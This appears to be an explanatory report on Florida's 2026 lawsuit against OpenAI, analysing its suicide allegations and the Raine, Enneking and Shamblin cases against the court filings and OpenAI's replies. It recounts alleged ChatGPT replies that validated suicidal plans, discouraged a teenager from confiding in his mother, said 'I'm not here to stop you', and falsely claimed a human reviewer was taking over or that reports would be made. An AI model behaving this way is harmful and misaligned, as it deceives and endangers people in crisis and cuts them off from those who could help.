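# The suicide allegations in Florida's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI

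## What did Florida file in June 2026, and what does it say about suicide?

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accuses them of marketing a dangerous product as safe. Among other dangers, he alleges that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI over harm to its users. Private plaintiffs had already filed more than 20 such lawsuits, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Some of these are wrongful-death suits, in which a dead person's family or estate sues those it holds responsible for the death.

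Suicide rarely has a single cause, and the state's accounts cover only the conversations between a person and a chatbot. Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide, or is worried about someone else, can call or text 988 at any hour. Many other countries have their own crisis lines.

ChatGPT answers messages in fluent, conversational prose. People use it through a website or an app, free or by subscription. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. OpenAI replaces this model periodically. The state links most of the deaths it describes to GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024. That year OpenAI also introduced a memory feature, which stores details from past conversations and uses them in later ones.

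### The parties, the court and the criminal inquiry

Uthmeier's office filed the case in the state circuit court for Highlands County, a rural county. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* (2026) lists the case number as 2026-CA-000295. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) has 83 pages and 309 numbered paragraphs. The plaintiff is the Department of Legal Affairs, the attorney general's own office, and lawyers from the private firm Keller Postman signed alongside the state's. The defendants are five linked OpenAI companies, from the nonprofit foundation at the top to the subsidiary that manages ChatGPT subscriptions. The state connects the case to Highlands County by alleging that thousands of people there use ChatGPT, but it places none of the deaths there. It sues only under Florida law and disclaims any federal claim, which can affect whether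 a state or federal court hears the case.

Altman is the sixth defendant, and the state wants him to pay personally. Its lawyers allege that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. Uthmeier told reporters that Altman had been "very central" to pushing the features Uthmeier considers most harmful, according to The Daily Record's *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI over child safety risks* (2026).

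The lawsuit is a civil case, so the state can win money and court orders, but nobody can go to prison. A separate, ongoing criminal inquiry grew out of a shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025 that killed two people and injured several others. The accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had consulted ChatGPT beforehand, and state prosecutors read the logs of those conversations. On 21 April 2026, Attorney General James Uthmeier announced that the Office of Statewide Prosecution would investigate whether OpenAI bears criminal responsibility. Florida law treats a person who aids or counsels a crime as equally guilty of it, and Uthmeier argued in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) that if ChatGPT were a person "it would be facing charges for murder." In a reply at the time, quoted by NPR, OpenAI said the chatbot had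 given factual answers available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity."

Suicide is a small part of that inquiry too. The prosecutors' subpoena covers March 2024 to April 2026 and demands OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others. If OpenAI complied, the state may have documents on how the company meant to treat suicidal users, but the complaint cites no such internal policy. Its evidence on what OpenAI knew comes from press reports, court testimony, former employees and the company's own publications. Uthmeier confirmed in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) that the criminal inquiry was still open on the day of the lawsuit. His later attempt to restrain OpenAI's development, reported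 in September in Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026), is part of the civil case.

### What kind of document a complaint is

A complaint sets out what the plaintiff says happened and why the law should give a remedy. Nobody has tested these claims when the complaint is filed. The defendant can deny them or argue that the alleged conduct broke no law even if it happened, and the plaintiff must eventually prove whatever remains in dispute.

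In paragraph 8 of the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office asserts "personal knowledge" of the defendants' public statements, such as OpenAI's advertisements and blog posts. It pleads everything else "upon information and belief," the usual formula for facts that a plaintiff has learned from others and believes to be true. All the accounts of suicide are pleaded on this weaker basis. The footnotes trace Adam Raine's account to the lawsuit his family brought in California in August 2025, Joshua Enneking's to another family's lawsuit of November 2025, and Zane Shamblin's to a CNN report. When the state quotes ChatGPT's words to one of them, it is repeating a quotation that a family's lawyers or a journalist had already published.

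Copying quotations from an earlier document is ordinary practice and does not make them wrong, but it adds no independent support for them. The state does not claim in the complaint that its own investigators examined any of these three people's chat logs.

### The ten counts

Florida pleads ten counts, which are separate legal grounds for holding a defendant liable. Four rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), the state's consumer-protection law. The other six rest mostly on common law, the rules that judges have built up through past decisions.

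| Count | What the state alleges, in plain words | Where suicide or self-harm comes in |
|---|---|---|
| I. FDUTPA, unfair practices | OpenAI's conduct offends public policy and substantially injures consumers | Self-harm tips within reach of children; a product that "promotes self-harm" (paragraph 177) |
| II. FDUTPA, unconscionable practices | The conduct shocks the conscience, and users must take the terms or leave them | ChatGPT "encouraged suicide and self-harm" (190) |
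| III. FDUTPA, deceptive practices | OpenAI made statements, and left things out, in ways likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | OpenAI withheld the risk that ChatGPT promotes self-harm to children (210) |
| IV. FDUTPA, children's data | OpenAI collects data from under-13s without proper notice or parental consent | Nowhere |
| V. Negligence | The defendants failed to take reasonable care in design, testing and warnings | Not by name; the state speaks of "violence and death" (246) |
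| VI. Gross negligence | They consciously disregarded a grave danger | Suicide appears in a list of dangers (253) |
| VII. Strict liability, design defect | ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer expects, or its risks outweigh its benefits | Unprompted "suggestions about self-harm or violence" (265–269) |
| VIII. Strict liability, failure to warn | Users got no adequate warning of known hazards | No warning that ChatGPT might make such suggestions (285) |
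| IX. Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI called ChatGPT safe for teenagers when it knew or should have known otherwise | Florida minors relied on this and harmed themselves (293–296) |
| X. Public nuisance | The defendants' conduct damages health and safety, which the whole public shares | Encouragement of self-harm (305) |

Count IX names only the OpenAI companies as defendants; the other nine counts also name Altman. Counts VII and VIII allege strict product liability, which does not require the state to prove carelessness. The state must still show that ChatGPT is legally a product, which it simply asserts in paragraphs 262 and 279. In the negligence and product-liability counts, the state also pleads proximate cause, a link between conduct and harm close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible.

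Each of the ten counts incorporates all the factual allegations by reference, so Raine's death is formally part of every count, even the one about children's data. Eight of the counts mention suicide or self-harm in their own text. "Self-harm" is the usual term, and "suicide" appears in only two paragraphs of the counts.

Some of that wording goes beyond the facts alleged earlier in the complaint. In paragraph 269, the state attributes "several deaths in Florida" to ChatGPT's advice on "self-harm or violence." The only deaths the complaint expressly places in Florida are four killings: the two at Florida State University and those of two University of South Florida graduate students in 2026. Raine lived in California, and the complaint does not mention where Enneking or Shamblin lived. In paragraph 296, the state alleges that Florida minors harmed themselves because they believed ChatGPT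 was safe, but it identifies no such minor anywhere in the 83 pages. As written, the fraud count has no named Florida victim, though the state may be holding evidence back for a later stage, as plaintiffs are allowed to do.

### How much of the complaint concerns suicide

Suicide takes up little of the complaint, with perhaps three pages on individual deaths. The opening summary, in paragraph 5, lists encouragement "into suicide" alongside mass shootings, professional embarrassment, lost critical thinking and addicted children. The main discussion is in paragraphs 77 to 91, within a part of the complaint that presents ChatGPT as a threat to public safety. It begins with research on chatbots and adolescents, including tests in which researchers posed as teenagers, and ends with five paragraphs on Raine. Paragraph 99 gives six short accounts under the heading of ChatGPT "fueling violence."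 Two concern the suicides of Enneking and Shamblin, and a third concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself.

The rest of the complaint covers a wide range of subjects. The Florida Attorney General's Office devotes six paragraphs to the Florida State University shooting, one more than to Raine, and also describes attacks in Maine, Las Vegas and British Columbia. Other passages deal with false information, including bad tax advice, unreliable medical advice, and cases ChatGPT invented, which courts fined lawyers for citing. About ten paragraphs cover studies that connect heavy chatbot use with weaker memory and reasoning, and there is a long account of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT allegedly persuaded that he had made a mathematical discovery. Count IV, on children's data, is 22 paragraphs. The longest run on a single theme, at 31 paragraphs, is a history of Altman's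 career and alleged dishonesty, and it contains nothing about suicide.

The state links suicide to its other allegations through a theory about ChatGPT's design. It argues that OpenAI built ChatGPT to keep people talking, because long conversations yield training data and paying subscribers, and that the same traits make it dangerous to someone in distress. The state points especially to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong or in danger, and to anthropomorphic design, which makes a chatbot speak as if it were a person with feelings. On this theory, Brooks's delusion and Raine's death have a common source. A court could accept this account of the design and still find that the state had not proved what led to any one death.

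### What Florida wants

The state asks for a jury trial, damages (including punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate for the loss), its legal costs, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation of FDUTPA. A violation is willful if the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. Uthmeier said that OpenAI and Altman could owe "potentially up to billions of dollars," NPR reported. At the maximum rate, one billion dollars in penalties would require 100,000 violations. The size of any penalty depends heavily on whether a violation is an advertisement, a user or a conversation, which the complaint leaves open.

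Florida also seeks permanent injunctions, which are court orders with no end date. One would stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without notifying their parents and getting verifiable parental consent, and the state spells out five conditions for it. Another would bar the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. A third, much vaguer, would prohibit all the practices that the state calls unlawful. None of the requests specifies what ChatGPT should do when a user talks about suicide, such as end the conversation or refer it to a human reviewer, a relative or the authorities. If the state wins, the court would have to work that out under the general ban.

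### What Uthmeier said, and how OpenAI first replied

Uthmeier announced the lawsuit the same day in West Palm Beach. According to *Florida sues OpenAI, citing FSU shooting* (Rohrer, 2026), he cited incidents around the country in which ChatGPT had helped users commit murders, mass shootings and suicides. The remarks reporters quoted from the event were mostly about children, deceived parents and the university shooting.

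He went further on suicide in the days around the filing. *Florida Sues OpenAI for Causing Consumers to Harm Themselves, Others*, published in the Daily Citizen by the Christian advocacy group Focus on the Family, quotes him telling CNN of "countless cases" in Florida of ChatGPT "empowering people to go out and hurt themselves." In an interview for FOX Business' *Florida AG says OpenAI 'exposed' to billions in potential damages*, he cited "countless examples," which he said "our evidence shows," of ChatGPT helping people, including children, find ways to kill themselves. The complaint contains nothing on that scale. On 4 June he posted a photograph of Enneking, a 26-year-old Florida resident, called him "one of the reasons we are suing," and said OpenAI had never alerted the authorities to Enneking's plans.

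The first news reports carried no response from OpenAI. Later on 1 June it released a statement, which WTXL's *Florida AG Uthmeier announces lawsuit against OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman* printed in full. The company expressed sympathy for families who have lost a child and said that minors "need significant protection." It said it had built a more protective version of ChatGPT for them, made that version the default when a user's age is uncertain, and added an age-prediction tool and parental controls. OpenAI neither disputed nor conceded any particular conversation in the complaint.

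It is also only about minors, while Enneking and Shamblin were adults. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026) quoted OpenAI's website, which says of users in general that the company trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and "guide people toward real-world support." The Daily Record cited a policy on alerting the police that applies to an imminent and credible risk of harm "to others," but Uthmeier's grievance over Enneking is about a risk to the user himself.

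Florida and OpenAI partly address different questions about children. Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age verification. OpenAI answers that it predicts age, which is different because a system can estimate that a user is probably 15 without checking a document. The state concedes that parental controls exist but objects that they work only if a family chooses to link its accounts, and that parents cannot ask to see what a child has typed. It says the controls date from September 2025, five months after Raine died.

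## What does the state say ChatGPT did in the case of Adam Raine, and how does OpenAI answer?

Adam Raine is the only minor whose suicide Florida describes by name. He was 16, lived in California with his parents and three siblings, and died on 11 April 2025. In paragraphs 87 to 91 of its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT validated his despair, helped him plan his death and wrote a farewell note for him. It also alleges that ChatGPT talked him out of a step that might have alerted his family.

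The state took this account from the lawsuit that Adam's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. In their original complaint, the parents quote far more of the conversations than Florida does, so readers can compare most of the state's sentences with the exchanges behind them. The family's law firm, Edelson PC, later filed a *First Amended Complaint*, which adds allegations about OpenAI's safety rules and testing but leaves the account of the conversations almost unchanged. In both versions, the family's lawyers chose which messages to quote.

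### From homework to crisis

According to his parents, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for help with geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish. He asked it about universities and how to become a doctor, and in October he studied California's driving rules with it. Late that autumn he started writing about loneliness, and about feeling nothing after the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to keep talking. The family objects that it did not suggest seeing a mental health professional. In December he wrote that when his anxiety was bad, he found the possibility of suicide calming. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch."

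The family alleges that from January 2025 ChatGPT answered his questions about methods of suicide, sometimes adding details of crisis services. On 10 March he asked whether it would consider him suicidal. It answered that he was describing suicidal ideation, the clinical term for persistent thoughts of suicide, and told him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. He also sent messages saying he would act that night. ChatGPT answered each by gently suggesting that he reach out for help, then continued the conversation.

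The family says Adam attempted suicide four times between 22 March and 4 April. He told ChatGPT about each attempt, and after the first he wrote that nobody else knew. ChatGPT comforted him after that attempt and then, the family alleges, discussed the method in technical detail. After the third, it warned him that he was in serious danger and suggested medical attention. After the fourth, it gave first-aid advice and, when he asked, again suggested that he see a doctor, but it did not insist when he played down the injury.

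On 24 March he wrote that he had tried to let his mother see an injury and that she had not remarked on it. ChatGPT replied that it had seen the injury. On 27 March he described a difficult talk with her about his mental health, and ChatGPT told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to her about this kind of pain. A few minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intentions where someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and suggested making their conversation the first place where someone really saw him.

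The family says that on 6 April ChatGPT discussed with Adam how his death would look and praised his plan as if it were a piece of writing. Early on 10 April he told it that he did not want his parents to blame themselves, and that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. ChatGPT replied that he did not owe them his survival and offered to help him write them a letter. That night it helped him take alcohol from his parents without their noticing. In the early hours of 11 April it answered technical questions about his preparations. His mother found him a few hours later.

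Adam's parents found the conversations when they searched his devices. His father told Congress that September that "a homework helper" had become a confidant "and then a suicide coach," as Fortune (2025) reported.

### How well the state's wording fits

Florida's account is broadly accurate. Every ChatGPT quotation in the five paragraphs also appears in the Raine family's complaint, and the most serious allegation, about the step that might have alerted them, closely matches the exchange of 27 March. In several of its own sentences, however, the state claims more than the messages show.

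The state alleges in paragraph 87 that ChatGPT helped Adam plan his death, "going so far as to write his suicide note for him." It cites paragraph 62 of the family's complaint, where ChatGPT asks whether he would want to write his parents a letter and offers to help with "every word," or just to keep him company while he writes. The family's lawyers describe this as an offer and quote no letter that ChatGPT wrote. They date the offer inconsistently, placing it five days before Adam's death in the complaint's introduction and the day before his death in the detailed account.

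Paragraph 87 also quotes messages from 24 March and 6 April and paraphrases one from 10 April without giving dates, so a reader could easily take separate conversations for one exchange. At least one of ChatGPT's replies looks worse when dated. In the state's version, its statement that it "won't try to talk you out of your feelings" reads like a response to suicidal thoughts in general. According to the family's complaint, ChatGPT wrote this on the day of Adam's second attempt, directly after he had written that he would do it one of these days. The family's quotation breaks off soon afterwards, so neither document shows what ChatGPT wrote next.

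In paragraph 88 the state alleges that ChatGPT "did not simply respond" but was "volunteering information that would assist in his death." Its example is from 24 March, when Adam asked ChatGPT whether anyone would notice his injury. ChatGPT told him that people who knew him well might, then added advice on hiding it. He had not asked for that advice, so "volunteering" is partly fair. But the advice was about concealing an attempt that had already happened, and the family's complaint contains better examples. The parents allege that on 21 March ChatGPT supplied further details about a method "without any prompting from Adam," and that on the last night it offered to improve his preparations. ChatGPT also came up with the idea of the letter.

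The state's claim in paragraph 90 that ChatGPT "never refused to participate in Adam's discussions" is harder to defend. On 21 March, when he pressed for specifics, ChatGPT at first resisted and gave him crisis resources. It answered only after he offered an innocent reason for asking, though the family points out that ChatGPT had suggested such a reason shortly before. ChatGPT therefore refused at least once, if only for a single message. The family's amended complaint makes a narrower claim, that OpenAI's systems never stopped any conversation with him, which is consistent with the published exchanges and would have served Florida almost as well.

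Florida also leaves out part of ChatGPT's reply on 27 March. After asking Adam not to leave the sign, ChatGPT wrote that if he ever wanted to talk to someone in real life, it could help him think through who might be safest, or they could keep it between themselves. The family reads this as ChatGPT making itself the gatekeeper to other people. OpenAI could point to the offer of help as a suggestion to confide in someone. But the offer to keep it between themselves undercuts that reading, and Adam had just said that he wanted to be stopped.

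Elsewhere, the state's version is milder than the source. Paragraph 91 quotes ChatGPT's message from the final hours, which attributed Raine's wish to die to exhaustion rather than weakness. The family quotes more of the message, in which ChatGPT declined to call the wish irrational and told him it was his to own. The state also omits the four attempts and the data on flagged messages, which would have strengthened its account.

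Paragraph 89 is the weakest of the five. The state quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on "how much more it can do with less guidance" to show that the company designed ChatGPT to give this kind of help. According to the state's footnote, Brockman was describing GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a year after Adam died. Adam had used GPT-4o. Brockman's remark is about how well a newer model works out what a task requires, so it is not evidence of how OpenAI meant an older one to treat a suicidal teenager.

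### Referrals to help, and flagged messages

None of the five paragraphs mentions that ChatGPT ever directed Adam to help, though both sides in the California case agree that it did. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times before his death, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reported that The Washington Post found 74 warnings against suicide in account data provided by the family's lawyers. The counts may differ only because OpenAI's could include advice to talk to a relative, which the newspaper's could leave out. Adam's father also saw messages about helplines "again and again" when he read the chats, particularly where Adam was asking for specific information, according to the Oman Observer.

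The family acknowledges these referrals in its complaint but calls them "perfunctory." Its lawyers quote the harmful replies at length but mostly summarise the referrals. The resistance of 21 March, for instance, appears only as a five-word note in square brackets. It is therefore hard to tell whether a given referral was a stock line with a phone number or a serious attempt to get him to call someone. A hundred brief notices spread over thousands of messages would be weak protection, particularly if ChatGPT then gave him the information he had requested.

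The family's other figures concern what OpenAI's software detected. The company runs a moderation system, which gives each message a probability that it contains self-harm, violence or other sensitive material. According to the original complaint:

| Measure | Figure the family gives |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Of these, scored above 50% confidence | 181 |
| Of these, scored above 90% confidence | 23 |
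| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | more than 20 |
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| Average daily use by March 2025 | 3.7 hours |

The family argues that OpenAI's systems tracked the crisis as it happened and did nothing to stop it. They add that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline." The rise in flagged messages is the most telling part of their argument, since a pattern over several months is harder to dismiss than any single score.

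Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. More than half of the flagged messages had confidence scores of 50% or lower. The family's lawyers stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, but suicide hotline referrals also contain the word, and long replies contain more words than short questions. The last photograph he sent, which showed his preparations, scored zero for self-harm risk, suggesting that the software failed to recognise the danger in it. The family answers that months of earlier messages should have made the photograph's meaning obvious.

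It is also unclear when the scores were produced. The lawyers had them on the day they sued, but do not explain in that passage how they got them. Outside developers can also run text and images through OpenAI's moderation tool, so someone could have scored the messages after Raine's death. Scores that OpenAI's own systems generated at the time would be evidence of what the company could have known, while scores that the lawyers generated later would show only what the tool could detect. Either way, the family describes automatic scoring and does not allege here that an employee read the messages and ignored them.

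### OpenAI's answer in court

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025 and denied responsibility for the death. It argued that any harm resulted, at least in part, from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT," as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It also questioned whether the death could be attributed to any "cause," according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*.

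OpenAI bases its misuse argument on its terms of use, which prohibited users from asking for advice about self-harm. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that OpenAI also relied on a provision in which users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output "as a sole source of truth or factual information." That provision fits a complaint about wrong information better than this one, because the parents mainly allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and gave him information that worked. To argue misuse, OpenAI also has to answer their allegation that ChatGPT suggested the innocent reason he gave on 21 March.

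In its defence, OpenAI also said that Raine had a documented history of depression and suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that he was taking medication that may have made them worse, according to The Shib Daily's *OpenAI Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safety Before Fatal Suicide Case*. The family's complaint partly supports the first point, because it quotes his message that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The claim about medication rests on records that are not public. His earlier history matters to whether ChatGPT caused his death, but it does not answer the allegation that ChatGPT responded badly to a boy who had told it about that history.

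OpenAI also said that in his last days and weeks Adam told ChatGPT he had "repeatedly reached out to people, including trusted persons in his life," MLex reported. The company presumably wants to show that other people could have stepped in. According to the family's complaint, he tried to show his mother an injury and later talked to her about his mental health, which partly supports OpenAI's point. But he had also written that only ChatGPT knew of his attempts, and when he considered telling his mother more, ChatGPT advised him against it. Both sides can therefore cite the same few days. The complete transcripts would show how often he approached someone and what ChatGPT replied when he told it.

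In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the day it filed its answer, OpenAI said Adam's family had used "selective portions of his chats that require more context." It expressed sympathy to the family and said its response included "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and circumstances. It had submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, so the public could not read them. In an update on 17 December, OpenAI said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that the company would follow the court's decision on the rest.

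The objection has some force, because the family's lawyers selected and shortened the messages, and Florida then chose from those excerpts and left out every referral to help. When the state sued in June 2026, news organisations had been reporting OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals for six months. The full conversations could show that ChatGPT tried harder to help than the excerpts suggest, but it is hard to think of a context that would make the reply of 27 March acceptable. The family is also willing to unseal most of the transcripts, which would be surprising if its lawyers thought the full text would ruin their case.

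### The family's reply

Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called OpenAI's response disturbing, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025). He also accused the company of failing to account for Adam's final hours. The Shib Daily quoted him as saying that ChatGPT gave the boy "a pep talk" and then offered to write a farewell note. His own firm's account contradicts that order, placing the offer about a day before the final conversation. His criticism still stands, because OpenAI's published statement and press reports of its answer focus on Adam's history, his conduct and the overall number of referrals, with little about those last messages.

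His colleague Eli Wade-Scott told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability, and said ChatGPT "was the last thing that Adam talked to before he ended his life." The Decoder reported that the family also says OpenAI released GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter. If so, the conversations would be a foreseeable result of the company's decisions, not of a user's misbehaviour.

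The two sides disagree more about which of ChatGPT's messages should count than about what it wrote. OpenAI emphasises how many times ChatGPT pointed Adam to help, and the family emphasises what it wrote when he was in the most danger. A jury could accept both accounts and would then have to decide whether a product that does both is defective.

### Where the case stands

The Raines are suing OpenAI and Altman on seven claims, including wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users. The case had not reached trial by late December 2025, and it became part of a larger proceeding in early 2026.

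Other plaintiffs had asked for their lawsuits to be coordinated, which in California means that one judge manages related cases from different counties. OpenAI supported the request and Matthew Raine opposed it. The lawyers asking for coordination included the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal organisation that had helped to file the Raines' original complaint but does not appear on the amended one. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, which coordinated the Raine case with 11 others. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gave the total as 13, but Murphy left one case out for now because the court had no confirmation of proper notice.

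Murphy also paused all 12 cases until a coordination judge took over. Until then, the parties could not file motions about evidence or challenge each other's pleadings, though they still had to discuss any outstanding requests for documents. The cases are now together in San Francisco, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, and OpenAI said that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. The Raines had sued first and on their own, but coordination meant they had to wait for the other cases.

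By August the proceeding had a new judge, Ethan Schulman. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported on 4 August that he had approved four co-lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a steering committee of six for the plaintiffs. Courts usually make such appointments before the main exchange of evidence and well before a trial. Neither Murphy's order nor Schulman's appointments decided whether ChatGPT's replies contributed to Adam's death, or whether OpenAI is liable for them.

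## What does the state say about Joshua Enneking, Zane Shamblin and the other adults?

Florida says much less about the adults who killed themselves than about Adam Raine. The Florida Attorney General's Office covers Joshua Enneking, Zane Shamblin and Stein-Erik Soelberg only in paragraph 99, which lists examples of ChatGPT "fueling violence." Enneking and Shamblin are odd inclusions in a list of killers and attackers, because they harmed nobody else. All three cases have also led to private lawsuits, which contain much that the state left out.

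### Joshua Enneking

Uthmeier has spoken publicly about Enneking more than about any other adult who died by suicide, but the complaint covers Enneking in fewer than 80 words. The state alleges that in 2025 ChatGPT "manipulated" him into suicide. It says ChatGPT called him "a pathetic excuse for a human being" and gave him tips on buying a weapon. It also says ChatGPT told him it would report his suicidal thoughts to the authorities if he described specific and imminent plans, but then did not.

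The Daily Citizen reported that Enneking, who was 26 and lived in Florida, died in August 2025. A petition by the families' lawyers, included with San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), gives his age as 32 in one place and 26 in another. The 32 is probably a copying error, since the petition gives the same age for another plaintiff, Hannah Madden.

Of the people whose suicides the state describes, only Enneking is known to have lived in Florida, and the state's lawyers did not mention it. His residence there would strengthen the counts that depend on harm to Florida consumers, but it would not fill the gap in the fraud count, which concerns minors. The state could still ask to amend its complaint to include it.

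The state's source is the lawsuit that Joshua Enneking's mother, Karen, filed in San Francisco on 6 November 2025. Tech Justice Law, one of the two organisations representing her, summarises the case in *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. According to this summary, he was using GPT-4o, which spent several months affirming his feeling that suicide was the only way out and also gave him detailed instructions on buying the weapon. On the day he died, he spent hours giving ChatGPT the kind of detail it had earlier told him would lead to police intervention, but nobody came. His mother's lawyers call these messages "a clear cry for help."

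Those hours are the most important fact missing from Florida's version, which reduces the episode to a promise that ChatGPT did not keep. If his mother's lawyers describe the day accurately, a man who asks what triggers a report and then supplies those details for hours seems more likely to want someone to step in than to want to avoid a report.

It is less clear what kind of failure this was. Escalation means passing a conversation that shows danger to a human reviewer, a relative or the authorities. Tech Justice Law says OpenAI had no human review system. OpenAI said in a 2026 blog post, described in a CNN story carried by KEYT, that a human reviewer checks flagged accounts to see whether the authorities should be told. But the post was about threats to other people and does not show how OpenAI handled suicidal users in August 2025.

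ChatGPT may have made the procedure up, since a language model produces plausible text and does not necessarily have access to its maker's internal rules. In that case it falsely assured a man in danger, which is a different failure from an alert that was raised and ignored. The internal policies that Florida's prosecutors demanded in April 2026 cover the month he died, so they may show which happened.

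The insult is also hard to judge because the state does not report what Enneking had written before it. Users can ask ChatGPT to be harsh with them, and if he had done so, the reply would be an extreme case of the agreeableness that the state calls sycophancy, though still unsafe to send to a suicidal man. If he had not, the reply would be a stranger fault, and hard to reconcile with the state's theory that OpenAI built ChatGPT to flatter people. Uthmeier's remarks point towards the first explanation. He said that ChatGPT "affirmed Joshua's lack of self-worth," according to The Capitolist's *Florida sues OpenAI* (2026), which suggests that Enneking had already expressed that opinion of himself.

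On the day his mother sued, OpenAI issued a statement about all of that day's filings. It called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the details, according to *You're not rushing. You're just ready*, by CNN's Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera. Neither that statement nor the company's later reply to Florida addresses Uthmeier's accusation that OpenAI never alerted the authorities.

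His mother's claims include wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. She also alleges that OpenAI aided and encouraged a suicide, which is a crime in California. Her lawyers cite that law to argue negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety law can itself establish carelessness. Her lawsuit is in the same coordinated proceeding as the Raines'.

### Zane Shamblin

Shamblin was 23 and had finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University two months before he died in Texas on 25 July 2025. His case is the best documented among the adults. Kuznia and colleagues reviewed nearly 70 pages of messages from his last night, along with excerpts from thousands of pages from the preceding months. His parents, Kirk and Alicia Shamblin, attached a transcript of that night to their lawsuit. In the Raine case, OpenAI objected that the family had selected which messages to present.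 That objection would therefore be weaker for Shamblin's final conversation, but it could still apply to the earlier months, from which the lawyers chose the excerpts.

#### The months before

He began using ChatGPT for coursework in October 2023. In The Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026), his parents contrast ChatGPT's early replies with its later ones. When he asked how it was doing in November 2023, it answered that it was a computer program without feelings. In January 2024, when he mentioned putting off finding a therapist, it encouraged him to see one. By late 2024 it was greeting him in slang like an old friend and using details its memory feature had saved.

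His parents blame changes that OpenAI made to the product. The comparison is useful because the user is the same, but he had changed too. He was writing to ChatGPT in slang, and chatbots tend to copy a user's tone. The informal style also predates GPT-4o, since some of ChatGPT's replies were already casual and in lower case in January 2024, four months before OpenAI released that model. GPT-4o may still have made the intimacy much stronger.

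ChatGPT's replies about his family are harder to explain as imitation. In late spring 2025 he described a moment of panic when his mother called about a job. ChatGPT answered as though he had grown up with harsh judgment at home, though his parents say nothing in his earlier chats suggested this. He stopped answering their calls on 4 June. On his mother's birthday he felt guilty for not texting her, and ChatGPT told him that he did not owe anyone his presence. It also praised him for not answering a call from his father.

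On 17 June his parents asked the police to check on him after seeing that his phone had not moved for days. He spoke to his parents while the officers were there, which was their last conversation. The next day ChatGPT told him he did not owe them a quick reply. On 4 July, though, it offered to help him write a short message to his relatives and said the message might mean something to them. His parents quote part of this offer alongside a reply from the same exchange that described his isolation as a "lifeboat."

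Kuznia and colleagues reported that he first raised suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT on 2 June. His parents say the discussion lasted almost four hours and that ChatGPT referred to the suicide hotline only twice. In early July, ChatGPT sent a message saying that a trained human was taking over. When he asked whether it could really do that, ChatGPT said that it could not, and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became serious.

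#### The final conversation

The last conversation began at about 11:35 p.m. on 24 July and ended at 4:11 a.m. Shamblin, who had been drinking, told ChatGPT that he had the means to kill himself, had written a note and intended to act that night. ChatGPT mostly answered with affection and approval, and at one point wrote, "I'm not here to stop you." It praised his note and sometimes asked how close he was to the point when he had said he would act.

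Several times he gave ChatGPT a chance to argue for staying alive. He mentioned a childhood pet that had once kept him from suicide, and ChatGPT answered that the pet would be waiting for him. He regretted that he would miss his brother's graduation, and it told him that this was not a failure. According to Kuznia and colleagues, his first farewell message came seven minutes after that reply.

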